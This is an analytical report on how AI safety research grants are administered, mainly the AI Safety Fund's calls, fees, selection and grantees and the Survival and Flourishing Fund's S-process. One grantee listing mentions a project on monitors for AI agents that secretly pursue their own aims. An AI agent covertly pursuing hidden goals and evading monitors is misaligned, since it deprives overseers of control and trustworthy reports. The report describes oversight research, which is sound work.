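In these examples, overhead can matter far more than the administrator's fee, so a funder that negotiates the fee and ignores overhead may miss the larger cost. Cutting the fee from 10% to 5% adds about $0.4 million for research when overhead is 15%, whereas raising overhead from 15% to 50% removes $1.8 million. That money isn't necessarily wasted, because a biology laboratory needs a safe building and somebody to maintain it.

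The AISF did not publish an overhead rate in its calls. Its biosecurity call limited each project's budget to $600,000 (Meridian Prime's *RFP*, 2024), and its call on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, set the limit at $500,000 (Meridian Prime's separate *RFP*, 2024). If these limits included overhead, a $600,000 biosecurity grant would have paid for about $545,000 of direct research at a 10% overhead rate but only $400,000 at 50%, so two applicants with identical budgets could have offered very different amounts of work.

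A grantee with its own fiscal sponsor can lose a further share of the grant. If a small group receives $500,000 and its sponsor keeps 10%, the group has $450,000 left. The sponsor's $50,000 is 11.1% of that, so it would exceed a limit like Foresight's, 10% of direct costs, if the funder counted the whole fee as overhead. To stay within the limit, the sponsor could keep no more than about 9.1% of the grant.

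### How fees affect the administrator's choices

A percentage fee is easy to agree on because nobody has to predict the workload. But the administrator earns more for handling more money, even if the work stays the same. With a 10% fee, a $600,000 grant brings in $60,000 and a $50,000 grant only $5,000, although both need a contract, reports and probably several reviewers. This gives the administrator a reason to prefer a few large grants, which could put small research groups at a disadvantage.

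The timing of the fee also affects the administrator's incentives. If the administrator takes its percentage when the funders pay in, it earns its income before choosing any projects, and careful supervision later only adds to its costs. If it takes the percentage when it pays the grantees, it earns more by spending quickly. That could help in a field where models become obsolete within months, but it could also encourage hasty decisions.

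A flat fee removes the reward for making the fund or its grants larger. The administrator earns more by keeping its own costs down, and it covers the extra cost if there is more work than expected. With a flat fee, each of the 100 or more proposals in the AISF's second round would have meant more reading for the same money, and an administrator might have responded with shorter reviews or stricter eligibility rules.

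Funders can combine a fixed payment with a fee for each award. For example, at invented prices of $300,000 plus $10,000 for each of the AISF's 23 awards, the administrator would receive $530,000, or 5.3% of a $10 million fund. This would at least tie some of the administrator's income to the number of grants that need supervision. It would also encourage the administrator to split the money into more awards, so funders would still need to set a minimum award size or agree the number in advance.

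Earning interest on undistributed grant money gives an intermediary an incentive to delay payments. Meridian Prime earned $238,234 in investment income in the year to September 2024, about half the average second-round award. Its tax return doesn't show whether that income went towards grants or Meridian's own costs.

At an assumed annual interest rate of 4%, the $5.2 million for the second round would have earned around $173,000 during the ten-month wait for the awards. An agreement can remove the incentive to delay awards by requiring all interest to go into the grant budget.

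Paying in instalments has a similar effect, because the administrator holds the unpaid part for longer. Foresight Institute normally pays its grants in one lump sum but may use instalments for larger, multi-year projects, with later payments depending on completed milestones and reports. Holding money back gives the administrator some power to deal with a failing project, but it also means the grantee has to cover salaries if an instalment is late, which is difficult for a small group with no reserves.

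## How an administrator turns a shared budget into grants

The AISF's funders decided what the fund was for, and Meridian ran most of the procedure that led to its 23 awards. The research the fund could support depended heavily on procedural choices that look like office work, such as whether to invite applicants or hold an open call, how long a project may last and how much it may cost.

### Setting the scope

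The four companies initially focused the fund on evaluation and red teaming. An April 2024 update from Meridian Prime, published by the Frontier Model Forum, listed three priorities for later open calls: identifying safety-critical risks, assessing strategies for dealing with them, and putting mitigations in place. The third priority meant the fund could now pay people to build safeguards as well as measure dangers.

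The 2024 calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic media. Meridian Prime issued them under its own name but did not explain in them who had chosen these subjects. An advisory body may have influenced the choice. In 2023 the Meridian Institute wrote that the fund would set up an Advisory Board to guide its strategy and priorities, but the companies' announcement, in almost the same words, described it as the Frontier Model Forum's board.

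The industry's influence is easier to trace in the definition of a frontier model. In its cybersecurity call, Meridian Prime linked the term to the FMF's definition: a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model therefore drops out of the category once a better one has been widely available for a year. This is sensible for a fund concerned with new dangers, but it meant that the companies' association had defined what independent researchers could study, and it steered them away from older models that may still have had many users.

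### Inviting the first grantees

For the first round, Meridian approached researchers it already considered suitable rather than publishing an open call. In April 2024 the Frontier Model Forum announced that awards to "solicited grantees" were under way. Researchers who had not been approached could only fill in a form to register their interest. The Forum didn't say in its update who drew up the list of people to approach, though drawing up that list is most of the selection in an invited round.

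Meridian promised to name the grantees in July 2024, but the names did not come out until November. The 12 awards in this round totalled $4 million, an average of about $333,000.

Invitations save time, and they make sense if only a handful of teams can do the work. Meridian didn't have to write a public call or read a hundred proposals before making its first grants. But a capable researcher nobody at the fund had heard of could not win a grant. An invited round also has no public pool of applicants, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate or compare the winners with unsuccessful applicants.

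The invitations may have influenced the second round too. In June 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* described two sets of tests completed earlier that year with AISF support, one by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and one by the research firm Nemesys Insights. The fund had not yet made its second-round awards, so both projects almost certainly belonged to the first round. SecureBio and Nemesys then won again in the open second round, where evaluators gave credit for previous projects. Their early invitations had given them a project to cite in their proposals, though they may simply have been among the best-qualified applicants.

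### SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio used its grant to develop the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well an AI model can help with practical problems in virus research. Laboratory work often fails for reasons that textbooks don't cover, and the test measures whether a model can look at the results and suggest what went wrong, as an experienced colleague can. The Frontier Model Forum described the test as 322 expert-validated questions with original photographs and microscope images.

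The methods are dual-use, meaning they can serve medicine or help someone cause harm. SecureBio left out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of the AI model Beam. A high score is therefore a warning sign rather than direct proof that a model can help someone make a weapon. It also doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the model's advice in a laboratory.

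The FMF and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, funded a separate study of that last question. Its designers planned to give novices a multi-step laboratory procedure and compare those who had an AI model's help with those who had only the internet. The FMF did not say whether any AISF money went into the study.

A test score means little without a human score for comparison. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to measure how well a group of experts performs on the VCT when working together. An earlier comparison with virologists working alone may have set too low a baseline, since people in real laboratories can work together. Another funder paid this small amount to make the AISF's product more informative.

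Beam's developers still used the VCT in 2026, but ran only the 107 questions that don't need images. They counted 279 questions in the full test and warned readers not to treat the result as a score for the whole. Their count is 43 lower than the FMF's, perhaps because they had a later version. They also ran a similar test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Beam answered 61% correctly, while SecureBio reports that the median expert scored below 31% on questions from their own field.

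The VCT is good evidence that a grant from the fund could produce something AI developers use. It also suits this kind of fund unusually well, because a small team can write a question set within a year and a developer can run it on each new model without the team's help.

### The open calls of late 2024

Meridian Prime opened the second round to anyone eligible. It issued three calls within a month, and each limited projects to one year.

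| Call | Opened | Proposals due | Largest budget | What a project could study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $600,000 | Frontier models, their applications, and related tools |
| Cybersecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $600,000 | Frontier models and their deployed versions |
| AI agents and synthetic media | 16 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | $500,000 | Frontier models and their deployed versions |

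In the biosecurity call, Meridian Prime asked for tests of whether models could help someone obtain dangerous pathogens, hide weapon-making from normal oversight, or use biodesign tools (specialised AI systems for designing biological molecules). It also invited work on safeguards, including unlearning, which removes hazardous knowledge from a model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training), and ways to make models with published weights harder to tamper with.

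The cybersecurity topics included finding new security holes, automating complex attacks and phishing. For uplift studies, Meridian Prime required participants who represented the relevant backgrounds and skill levels. The comparison groups could include people with ordinary software tools, internet access or an expert coach. Each extra group needs more participants, so a thorough study could use up a $600,000 budget.

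Meridian Prime wanted ways to verify an agent's identity, detect tampering, and notice when the agent begins to behave unexpectedly. The same call covered watermarks and other methods of showing where a picture, recording or text came from.

Two of the calls restricted projects to "frontier AI models and their deployed versions", a looser rule than the one from April 2024, which covered deployed versions only. The biosecurity call had to be broader still, because a biodesign tool isn't a general-purpose model, and outsiders can't remove knowledge from a model's weights unless the developer gives them access. Under the stricter rule, Meridian would have invited proposals that many applicants could not have carried out.

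### Who could apply, and for what

Academics, independent researchers, non-profits and "mission-driven" companies could apply, though US sanctions prevented the fund from paying people in certain countries, as the grant-listing site fundsforNGOs noted. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy.

The one-year limit favoured work with a definite product, such as a benchmark. It was a poor fit for doctoral projects, which normally take several years, and for studies that follow the same abilities through several generations of models. In its cybersecurity call, Meridian asked for better methods of forecasting AI's effects on cyber attacks, but a researcher can't check a three-year forecast within a one-year grant. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, by comparison, accepts multi-year projects and has no fixed minimum or maximum award.

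The size of the grants also affected who applied. Meridian planned to fund eight to ten projects across biosecurity and cybersecurity at $350,000 to $600,000 each, or $2.8 million to $6 million in total. A request for $40,000 to cover a few months of research was well below that range. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety research among other causes, spread its money much more widely. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* that it had paid about $5.4 million to 141 grantees, an average of roughly $38,000.

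A few large grants can pay for laboratory work, human participants and a proper team, and they leave the administrator with fewer projects to supervise, whereas many small grants give newcomers a chance and waste less money if one project fails. Meridian's grant range mostly limited the competition to established groups or people who could assemble one quickly.

Applicants had 63 days to prepare proposals for the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls and 46 days, including the winter holidays, for the agents call. University researchers could have less time. UC Santa Cruz forwarded the first two calls to its researchers on 4 December 2024, nine days after Meridian had stopped accepting questions about them. The researchers also had to file an internal form and meet the university's own deadlines before applying to the fund.

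### Reviewing the proposals

Meridian Prime published the same eight criteria in all three calls:

- **Impact:** whether people could put the results to practical use.
- **Feasibility:** whether the project had a clear timeline and milestones.
- **Relevance:** whether the work applied directly to frontier models.
- **Peer review:** how the applicants would get feedback from other researchers.
- **Technical qualifications:** the team's degrees, publications and previous projects.
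- **Ethics:** how the team would handle sensitive findings and treat its collaborators.
- **Equity:** how the project would help underserved groups in the research community.
- **Accessibility:** whether the team would release its work openly or had good reason not to.

The calls gave no weights for these criteria, so applicants couldn't tell whether a brilliant idea would make up for a short publication list. Meridian Prime was open to newcomers with a promising and well-defined project, and advised them to recruit named experts as advisers, which is most useful to people who already know such experts.

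The emphasis on practical use probably had more influence than any formal exclusion. A benchmark that a developer can run next month does well on impact, feasibility and relevance. Theoretical work on why models learn harmful behaviour might matter more in the long run, but applicants would find it harder to promise usable results. The fund accepted only technical projects, which excluded research on how AI companies make decisions. Its promise not to penalise criticism of its funders therefore did not help researchers who wanted to study how those funders were managed.

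Meridian referred to "our grant evaluators" but did not name them in the calls. Two of the documents still have a page header from May 2024 that labels them as draft terms of reference for what seems to be a technical review, so Meridian may have been planning expert assessment six months before the calls opened. The header doesn't show who the experts were, or whether they scored proposals, advised Meridian's staff or made the decisions.

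### Selecting the second-round grantees

The Frontier Model Forum named the 11 second-round grantees on 11 December 2025. Their projects were selected from more than 100 proposals. The average award, roughly $470,000, was about 40% larger than in the first round.

The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19.3% of its applications, a rate whose total includes those rejected without a full review. This rate isn't strictly comparable with the AISF's, because the FMF wrote of "competitive" proposals and may have left out ineligible or very weak ones. If so, the AISF accepted an even smaller share of all its applicants.

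The subjects in this table are inferred from the project titles, since the FMF did not match the awards to particular calls.

| Grantee | Project | Apparent subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting biological threats with AI | Biosecurity |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming | Biosecurity |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | Biosecurity |
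| SecureBio | Testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Biosecurity |
| Morgan State University | Comparing people's cybersecurity work with and without AI | Cybersecurity |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and uplift study, apparently on industrial control systems | Cybersecurity |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Risks from agents that can operate a computer | Cybersecurity |
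| Apollo Research | Monitors for agents that secretly pursue their own aims | Agents |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Agents |
| University of Toronto | The role of sanctions among interacting language models | Agents |
| FAR.AI | Measuring the gap between safety and attackers in language models | General |

None of the titles mentions watermarks or synthetic media, although Meridian had asked for such work. Those proposals may have been weaker, or the people choosing may have cared less about the subject. Seven of the 11 projects are in biosecurity or cybersecurity, where Meridian had initially planned eight to ten.

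The grantees also seem to have asked for nearly as much as they could. If seven projects had a ceiling of $600,000 and four had a ceiling of $500,000, the fund could have awarded them at most $6.2 million. It awarded about $5.2 million, or 84% of that. Applicants can easily come to treat a ceiling as a target, because asking for much less doesn't guarantee a better chance.

It is still unclear who made the final choice. Meridian collected the proposals in January 2025. In June it announced that it was closing, and the FMF took over. The AI Safety Fund's home page carried a notice to applicants that the FMF would announce the outcome. Meridian could have picked the winners before it left, or handed over a shortlist or unread proposals. The FMF referred only to "a rigorous review process". If the FMF's staff made the decisions, an association that the AI companies control chose which researchers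 would test those companies' models.

Meridian asked unsuccessful applicants for permission to show particularly strong proposals to other philanthropists. This requires very little from an administrator and could get good work funded that doesn't fit the budget, but the FMF's announcement doesn't mention any grants that came about this way.

### Agreements and payment

Meridian Prime published a template grant agreement with its calls, and applicants had to confirm in advance that they could sign it. This prevents a winner from spending months arguing over terms while the money sits unused. It also gives the administrator most of the bargaining power, since applicants have to object to a clause before anyone has read their proposal. Independent researchers, who don't have a large university's lawyers to check the template, may have to sign it without legal advice.

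The calls give no payment schedule or dates for progress reports, which the agreement normally sets. They also give no date for a decision. The public announcement came 325 days after the first deadline, on 20 January 2025. The awards came earlier, in November, and the FMF's statement that the grantees "have received" the money suggests that it had already paid at least some of them.

Other funders gave applicants a better idea of when to expect a decision. The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, ran a call during the same winter. Its *Systemic Safety Grants* listed a deadline of 26 November 2024, an expert panel in early January, final decisions by mid-January and a start on 5 February, 71 days after the deadline. These were planned dates, and the institute may have missed some. Foresight Institute aims to decide within eight weeks.

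An open-ended wait is hardest on small organisations. A university can keep a professor on its payroll for ten months while a proposal is pending, but a three-person group may have to take other work or let somebody go. The wait also delays results. A one-year project that began in November 2025 would finish around November 2026, about 22 months after the applicants described it to the fund.

### Reporting and publication

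Some findings about biological risks could help an attacker, which complicated the fund's promise to publish its results. Under the accessibility criterion, which partly addressed this problem, Meridian expected open-source release by default but let applicants argue for restrictions where openness could cause harm. SecureBio's test is an example of limited release. The FMF described its questions as available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

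Nemesys waited longer for its work to be published. It had written about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, organised by the steps needed to carry out an attack. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the prompts, the software for using them and the related papers would come out after an information hazard review, which checks whether publication would itself be dangerous. The Forum did not name the reviewers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a December 2025 paper by Ackerman and colleagues on a "biothreat benchmark generation framework". Judging by its title, this is the Nemesys work, published about six months after the Forum's update.

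The FMF said an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would examine all the results of its laboratory study with Sentinel Bio before publication. That review would determine whether and when to release them.

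## Regranting bodies that choose the grantees themselves

Applicants to the AI Safety Fund could read its criteria but couldn't find out who would apply them. Some other funders instead pick people whose judgement they trust and give them few written criteria.

A regranting body's grants depend on who chooses them. New staff would have different ideas about which research matters and would fund different work, whereas new staff at an administrator that follows a procedure agreed with the funders should make roughly the same grants as before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) encourages applicants to try again in later rounds because different people with different views will probably read their proposals.

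### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants to projects concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who also backed the AISF. SFF is only partly a regranting body, because it organises the selection of grantees and publishes recommendations but leaves payment to others. A related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, pays the grants to businesses. Donor-advised funds seem to pay at least some of the grants to charities, since SFF warns that these funds' checks can add one to three months.

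Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed SFF's method, which it calls the S-process. The "S" stands for simulation, because the software shows how the money would be divided if a funder trusted different advisers to different degrees. SFF and its funders invite these advisers, called recommenders, for each round.

For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much value each additional dollar would have. The curve can fall or stay level but not rise. An algorithm then gives each dollar in turn to the applicant for whom it would have the most value, until the recommender's budget runs out.

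### A worked example

Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. She rates the three possible steps for applicant A at 10, 6 and 2, and those for applicant B at 8, 5 and 1. The first $100,000 goes to A, whose first step has the highest rating. The second goes to B, whose first step is rated 8. The third goes to A, because A's second step (6) is rated higher than B's second (5). A therefore receives $200,000 and B receives $100,000.

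The same ratings work for any budget. With $200,000, each applicant would get $100,000, and with $400,000, the extra step would go to B. Only the comparison between her own ratings counts, so she can't direct more money to her favourites by doubling all of them.

A second recommender in this example has $100,000. He rates A's steps at 9, 1 and 0 and those of a third applicant, C, at 7, 3 and 1. He sees no value in B. The ratings depend on an applicant's total funding, so if somebody else has already paid for A's first step, he uses the rating for the second.

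If the first recommender spends all her money before the second recommender starts, A already has $200,000. He sees no value in funding another step for A, so he funds C. If he goes first instead, he pays for A's first step and has nothing left for C. She then funds B's first step, A's second and B's second.

| Rule | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First recommender goes first | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
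| Second recommender goes first | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Both share costs in proportion to their budgets | $200,000 | $125,000 | $75,000 |

A's grant is the same either way, but C's depends entirely on the order of turns. The second recommender does better by going last, after his colleague has funded the applicant they both like. He could also send his money to C in either order by understating his rating of A as 6 instead of 9.

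Smaller steps reduce the advantage of going last. If the two recommenders took turns paying $1,000 at a time, it would hardly matter who started. But each would pay half of the shared cost, A's first $100,000, even though the second recommender has only a quarter of the total money.

The table's last row shows a fairer rule, which Habryka (2026) describes in *Lightcone Commons*, his announcement of a funding platform based on the S-process. People who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. For A's first step, the first recommender pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. Her remaining $225,000 covers B's first step, A's second and a quarter of B's second. He gives his remaining $75,000 to C. The order of turns no longer matters, but the second recommender could still get C the full $100,000 by hiding his interest in A. The main protection against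 this is that recommenders discuss their ratings with each other and with the funder, who may stop trusting a recommender whose ratings don't match his arguments.

### How much the funder controls

The funder applies the same method to the recommenders. Suppose he has $400,000 and rates each successive $100,000 allocated through the first recommender at 10, 9, 7 and 3, and through the second at 8, 5, 2 and 1. The four highest ratings are 10, 9, 8 and 7, so the first recommender gets a budget of $300,000 and the second gets $100,000, as in the example above.

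The 2025 round suggests that these ratings can greatly affect the outcome. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve recommenders, six of them on the Main Track. Three served on the Freedom Track, which covers ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and three on the Fairness Track, which covers ways to use AI to help people with little power. SFF also added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated recommender that averages the views of all twelve people equally.

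| Recommenders | People | SFF's estimate | Amount recommended | Average per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.50 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.66 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.60 million |
| Synthetic mean | none | none | $3.58 million | not applicable |

SFF had expected the two smaller tracks to receive similar amounts, but the average Freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much money as the average Fairness recommender. The most likely explanation is that Tallinn trusted the Freedom recommenders' choices more, though he also made some final adjustments to the grants.

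A track's recommenders affected where its money went more than its theme did. Applications flagged for freedom, alone or together with fairness, received $11.8 million from all recommenders combined. The Freedom recommenders allocated $14 million, so they must have given at least $2.2 million to applications that were not flagged for freedom.

Tallinn can steer the process at nearly every stage. He publishes his priorities, has a say in who the recommenders are, weights their advice and adjusts the result. SFF says that funders "always have final say", and they may also make grants the process didn't endorse. The recommenders are free to form their own opinions, but they can't make him act on them. Earlier rounds had more than one funder. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) names Jed McCaleb alongside Tallinn. Even then, SFF offered the funders a shared way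 of choosing grants without becoming the legal owner of their money, so they kept control that they would have given up by donating to a charity such as Meridian Prime.

A funder who still has the money can also decide to spend more of it. The totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* exceeded the top of SFF's estimate in every round from late 2022 to 2024. The 2025 total was $34.33 million, compared with a predicted $10–20 million, while a round in late 2019 distributed only $2.01 million. The AISF's administrator had a fixed pool, so it would have had to ask its funders for more money to spend more on an unusually good set of proposals.

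About $9.7 million of the 2025 total, or 28%, consisted of matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the grantee raised money elsewhere. The algorithm favoured applicants who accepted this condition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, had to raise $1.39 million from others by the end of 2025 to collect its full pledge of the same amount.

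SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. The three tracks were to return, with an estimated $10–20 million for the Main Track and unchanged estimates for the two specialised tracks. SFF also added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, at $2–4 million each. It planned to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November.

### Manifund and budgets for individuals

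Manifund, a US charity, gives individuals, whom it calls regrantors, a budget to spend on projects they choose without an algorithm. Many of them work in AI safety. A regrantor can pick a proposal from Manifund's website or encourage somebody to write one, and then explains publicly why it deserves the money. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and serves a charitable purpose before paying it. The programme is much smaller than SFF's.

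Manifund's donors give up more control than Tallinn does. Once they donate, the charity owns the money and, like any American sponsor, must be free to refuse a grant. Donors can still influence the programme by choosing which regrantors to support, or by not giving again. But a donor veto over each grant would defeat the purpose of giving the regrantor a budget.

When a proposal is funded, anyone can see who made the decision and read the reasons. Unsuccessful applicants may learn very little, because regrantors do not have to formally reject a proposal, and a project can go unfunded just because none of them takes it up.

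SFF also gives budgets to individuals. These "speculators", chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, can approve advance payments called Speculation Grants before the recommenders have finished. An application without a Speculation Grant isn't guaranteed a place in the round. Recommenders can still add it, but SFF describes this as rare, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. For most applicants, a single speculator, who may be anonymous, therefore makes the first decision.

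Habryka's Lightcone Commons has a similar arrangement. In his example, an invited grantor gives a project $10,000 straight away. If the next full round awards money to the same project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors who anticipate the evaluators' choices can therefore keep making grants, while others may run out of money. This rewards predicting the evaluators' opinions, which isn't quite the same as finding good research.

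### Selling judgement as a service

Lightcone Commons lets more funders delegate their judgement. Habryka expected the funders to distribute $15–25 million in its first round and to settle their recommendations by about 22 October 2026. The funders he named include Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. They can read the applications before committing any money. They can rely on the platform's evaluators, bring their own or choose projects themselves. Habryka suggests about ten hours of reading for a funder who doesn't yet trust any of the evaluators, and about 50 for one who wants to choose without them.

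Funders can withdraw until the round is final. After that, they have two months to pay, and Habryka will bar funders who miss the deadline from future rounds. They can send the money directly or through his non-profit and a related company, which may refuse to handle a particular grant. Funders cannot block each other's grants, so a funder who thinks a project is harmful can only withhold their own money and argue against it.

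The standard fee is 5% on top of the grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators, on the money directed through them. If funders delegated all of a $20 million round, they would pay $1 million in fees, including $400,000 to evaluators. Evaluators earn more when funders trust them with more money, which rewards persuasive writing as well as a good record. This also gives them a reason to publish their reasoning, an incentive that Meridian's unnamed evaluators didn't have.

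### Speed

Delegating the choice of grantees doesn't necessarily make it faster. A full SFF round takes six to eight months from launch to recommendations. In 2026, applications for the main round closed on 22 April, about five months before the planned announcement, and SFF expected to pay by the end of the year. SFF's process was probably faster than the AISF's second round, but a well-organised committee could be faster than both, judging by the UK AI Security Institute's timetable for its Systemic Safety grants.

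Speculation Grants are faster because one person can approve them, so an organisation that needs money to keep an employee doesn't have to wait for twelve people to finish their discussions. According to SFF, most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month, and charities typically receive their money about 20 business days after approval. By the time SFF announced its 2025 results, $6.15 million of the recommended funding had already gone out as Speculation Grants.

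Grants decided quickly can also be larger than the later evaluation supports. In 2025, seven organisations on SFF's list received Speculation Grants that exceeded their final recommendations by a combined $590,000, and they kept the difference. The excess was less than a tenth of the advance payments to recommended organisations, but that figure leaves out any grants to applicants whom the recommenders then turned down, so the real rate of disagreement could be higher.

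### Breadth of judgement

A committee that seeks agreement tends to favour proposals that most members find acceptable. FWF, Austria's main research funder, has a board that includes 69 researchers as scientific consultants and usually decides unanimously, according to its *Funding decisions*. SFF instead deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others aren't.

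An unusual project's chance of funding can depend heavily on how many evaluators must be enthusiastic about it. Suppose six evaluators independently judge an unusual but excellent project, and each has a 20% chance of being enthusiastic. If one enthusiastic evaluator is enough, the project's chance of funding is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. If at least four must be enthusiastic, the chance is less than 2%.

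Bad ideas are also more likely to get funded this way. If each evaluator has a 5% chance of wrongly backing a worthless project, the chance that at least one does so is about 26%, while a majority would almost never do so. For ordinary research, the loss is limited to the grant. The argument for a veto is much stronger when a project could hurt people outside the process, for instance by publishing a method for making a virus more dangerous.

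Real evaluators aren't independent, since they talk to each other and the same funder helps to choose them. But the 2025 results show large differences in their preferences. MIRI received $1.6 million, 97% of it from the three Freedom recommenders. Two AISF grantees also received money. FAR.AI got $919,000, nearly three-quarters of it from the synthetic average of all twelve recommenders, and SecureBio got $754,000, all from the Main Track. Organisations can evidently win grants through both kinds of process, though SFF gave SecureBio general support rather than money for a one-year project.

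SFF has also become more tolerant of open disagreement. In 2020, any recommender could keep an organisation off the published list of endorsed grants, although a funder could still pay it (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2020). In 2025, recommenders could instead put a public mark of disapproval beside a grant. At least two did so for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which still received a recommendation of $667,000. A committee that needed broad agreement would probably have rejected the grant.

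*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of SFF's $34 million in 2025 funding went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. The rest went to subjects including fertility, forecasting and mathematics. SFF's new theme rounds are partly an attempt to reach groups that its usual recommenders had not supported.

### Conflicts of interest

People who know a small field well are likely to know the applicants, and may work with them. Two of the Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI, which applied in the same round. Only $46,000 of MIRI's recommendation came from the Main Track, which is consistent with the two having taken no part in judging MIRI but doesn't prove it. SFF did not explain in its announcement how it handles such cases. Habryka, who helped design the S-process, leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which received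 a recommendation of $1.3 million.

Committees face conflicts of interest too, and usually handle them by having the conflicted member leave the room. This works less well for a single regrantor, because nobody is left to make the decision. Manifund's public explanations help, since a reader who knows that a regrantor and a grantee used to work together can point it out. Readers can't do this when the recommender is anonymous. In 2025, SFF let three of its twelve recommenders withhold their names, perhaps so that they could criticise applicants they would meet again.

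Changing the evaluators limits how long any one person's friendships can influence grant decisions. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists three Main Track recommenders, none of whom was listed for that track a year later. The smaller tracks changed less. Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track in both years, as did Irene Solaiman on the Fairness Track.

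### Accountability to applicants

SFF publishes far more about its money than the AISF did. It lists how much each track recommended for an organisation and which charity will receive the payment. In 2025, the fiscal sponsor Ashgro was to receive seven of the listed grants and half of an eighth on behalf of its projects. SFF also lets recommenders publish their ratings and notes if they protect the identities of anonymous colleagues and the privacy of applicants.

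SFF offers feedback only to organisations that the recommenders chose to support. A rejected applicant can wait five months and learn only that the answer is no. Recommenders only have to skim each eligible application, so the applicant doesn't know whether anyone read beyond the summary. In the more traditional system described in the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Evaluation procedure*, referees judge each proposal against set criteria, and applicants can read the anonymised recommendations afterwards. These may be wrong or unhelpful, but they give applicants something to correct or contest.

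Nobody has good evidence that trusted individuals choose better AI safety research than committees do. SFF can't easily find out, because it generally doesn't follow grantees' work after a grant and leaves any reporting requirements to the funder. Tallinn can reduce a recommender's influence in the next round, but without a record of what earlier grants achieved, he has to judge recommenders largely by whether he found their arguments convincing.

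## What protects grantees from the funders

SFF is open about Jaan Tallinn's control over its grants, and he doesn't run an AI company whose models the applicants might test. Many AISF applicants, by contrast, proposed to look for dangerous abilities in products that the fund's backers sell, so they had more reason to worry about what a funder could do to them.

A funder can influence research at several points, and each takes a different rule to block.

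| Route of influence | Rule that could block it | Did the AISF have the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the topics | Outsiders choose the topics, or applicants propose their own | Partly: applicants could propose other topics within each call's subject |
| Picking the reviewers | The administrator appoints them and publishes their names and ties | No published names |
| Reading applications | Funders see nothing without the applicant's consent | Only for sharing with other possible funders |
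| Vetoing awards | The administrator's decision is final | In law under Meridian Prime; no known rule since 2025 |
| Controlling publication or intellectual property | The grantee decides, apart from an outside check for dangerous details | Open release by default; contract terms unknown |
| Granting or withdrawing model access | The research needs only public access | Yes, for most projects |
| Declining to renew the fund | Funders commit money for several years | No known commitment |

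### The promise to critics

In all three of its 2024 calls, Meridian Prime described the fund as independent and promised that "critical views of AISF funders will not preclude research proposals from being awarded funds."

A known critic of OpenAI could at least point to this sentence if Meridian refused to consider her proposal. But the promise only rules out automatic rejection. A reviewer who disliked her views could still give her a low score for feasibility. The promise also covers only the views she holds when she applies. If her project later produced a result that embarrassed OpenAI, she would have to rely on her contract for protection.

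Meridian, which made the promise, closed before the second-round awards. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF)'s current description of the fund still calls the research independent, but no longer says the same of its administration and doesn't repeat the assurance to critics. People who applied in January 2025 had a promise from Meridian but received their decisions from the FMF, which has not said publicly whether it considers itself bound by that promise.

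Applicants also had little control over who read their proposals. Meridian Prime asked for permission before showing strong applications to "other potential funders", which leaves open whether the existing funders needed permission. A proposal to break a model's safeguards can be useful to the company that makes the model, even if the project is never funded. The FMF presumably received the applications when it took over the unfinished round, so the companies' association may have read proposals that researchers had sent to an outside administrator.

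### Topics

Funders' influence over the choice of subject is the hardest to object to, because every funder has to choose one. The reading lists in the calls give some idea of whose work shaped the AISF's subjects. Meridian Prime recommended papers by Anthropic and OpenAI for biosecurity, and OpenAI's paper on governing agents for the subject of agents. Applicants could reasonably take these as hints about what the fund wanted.

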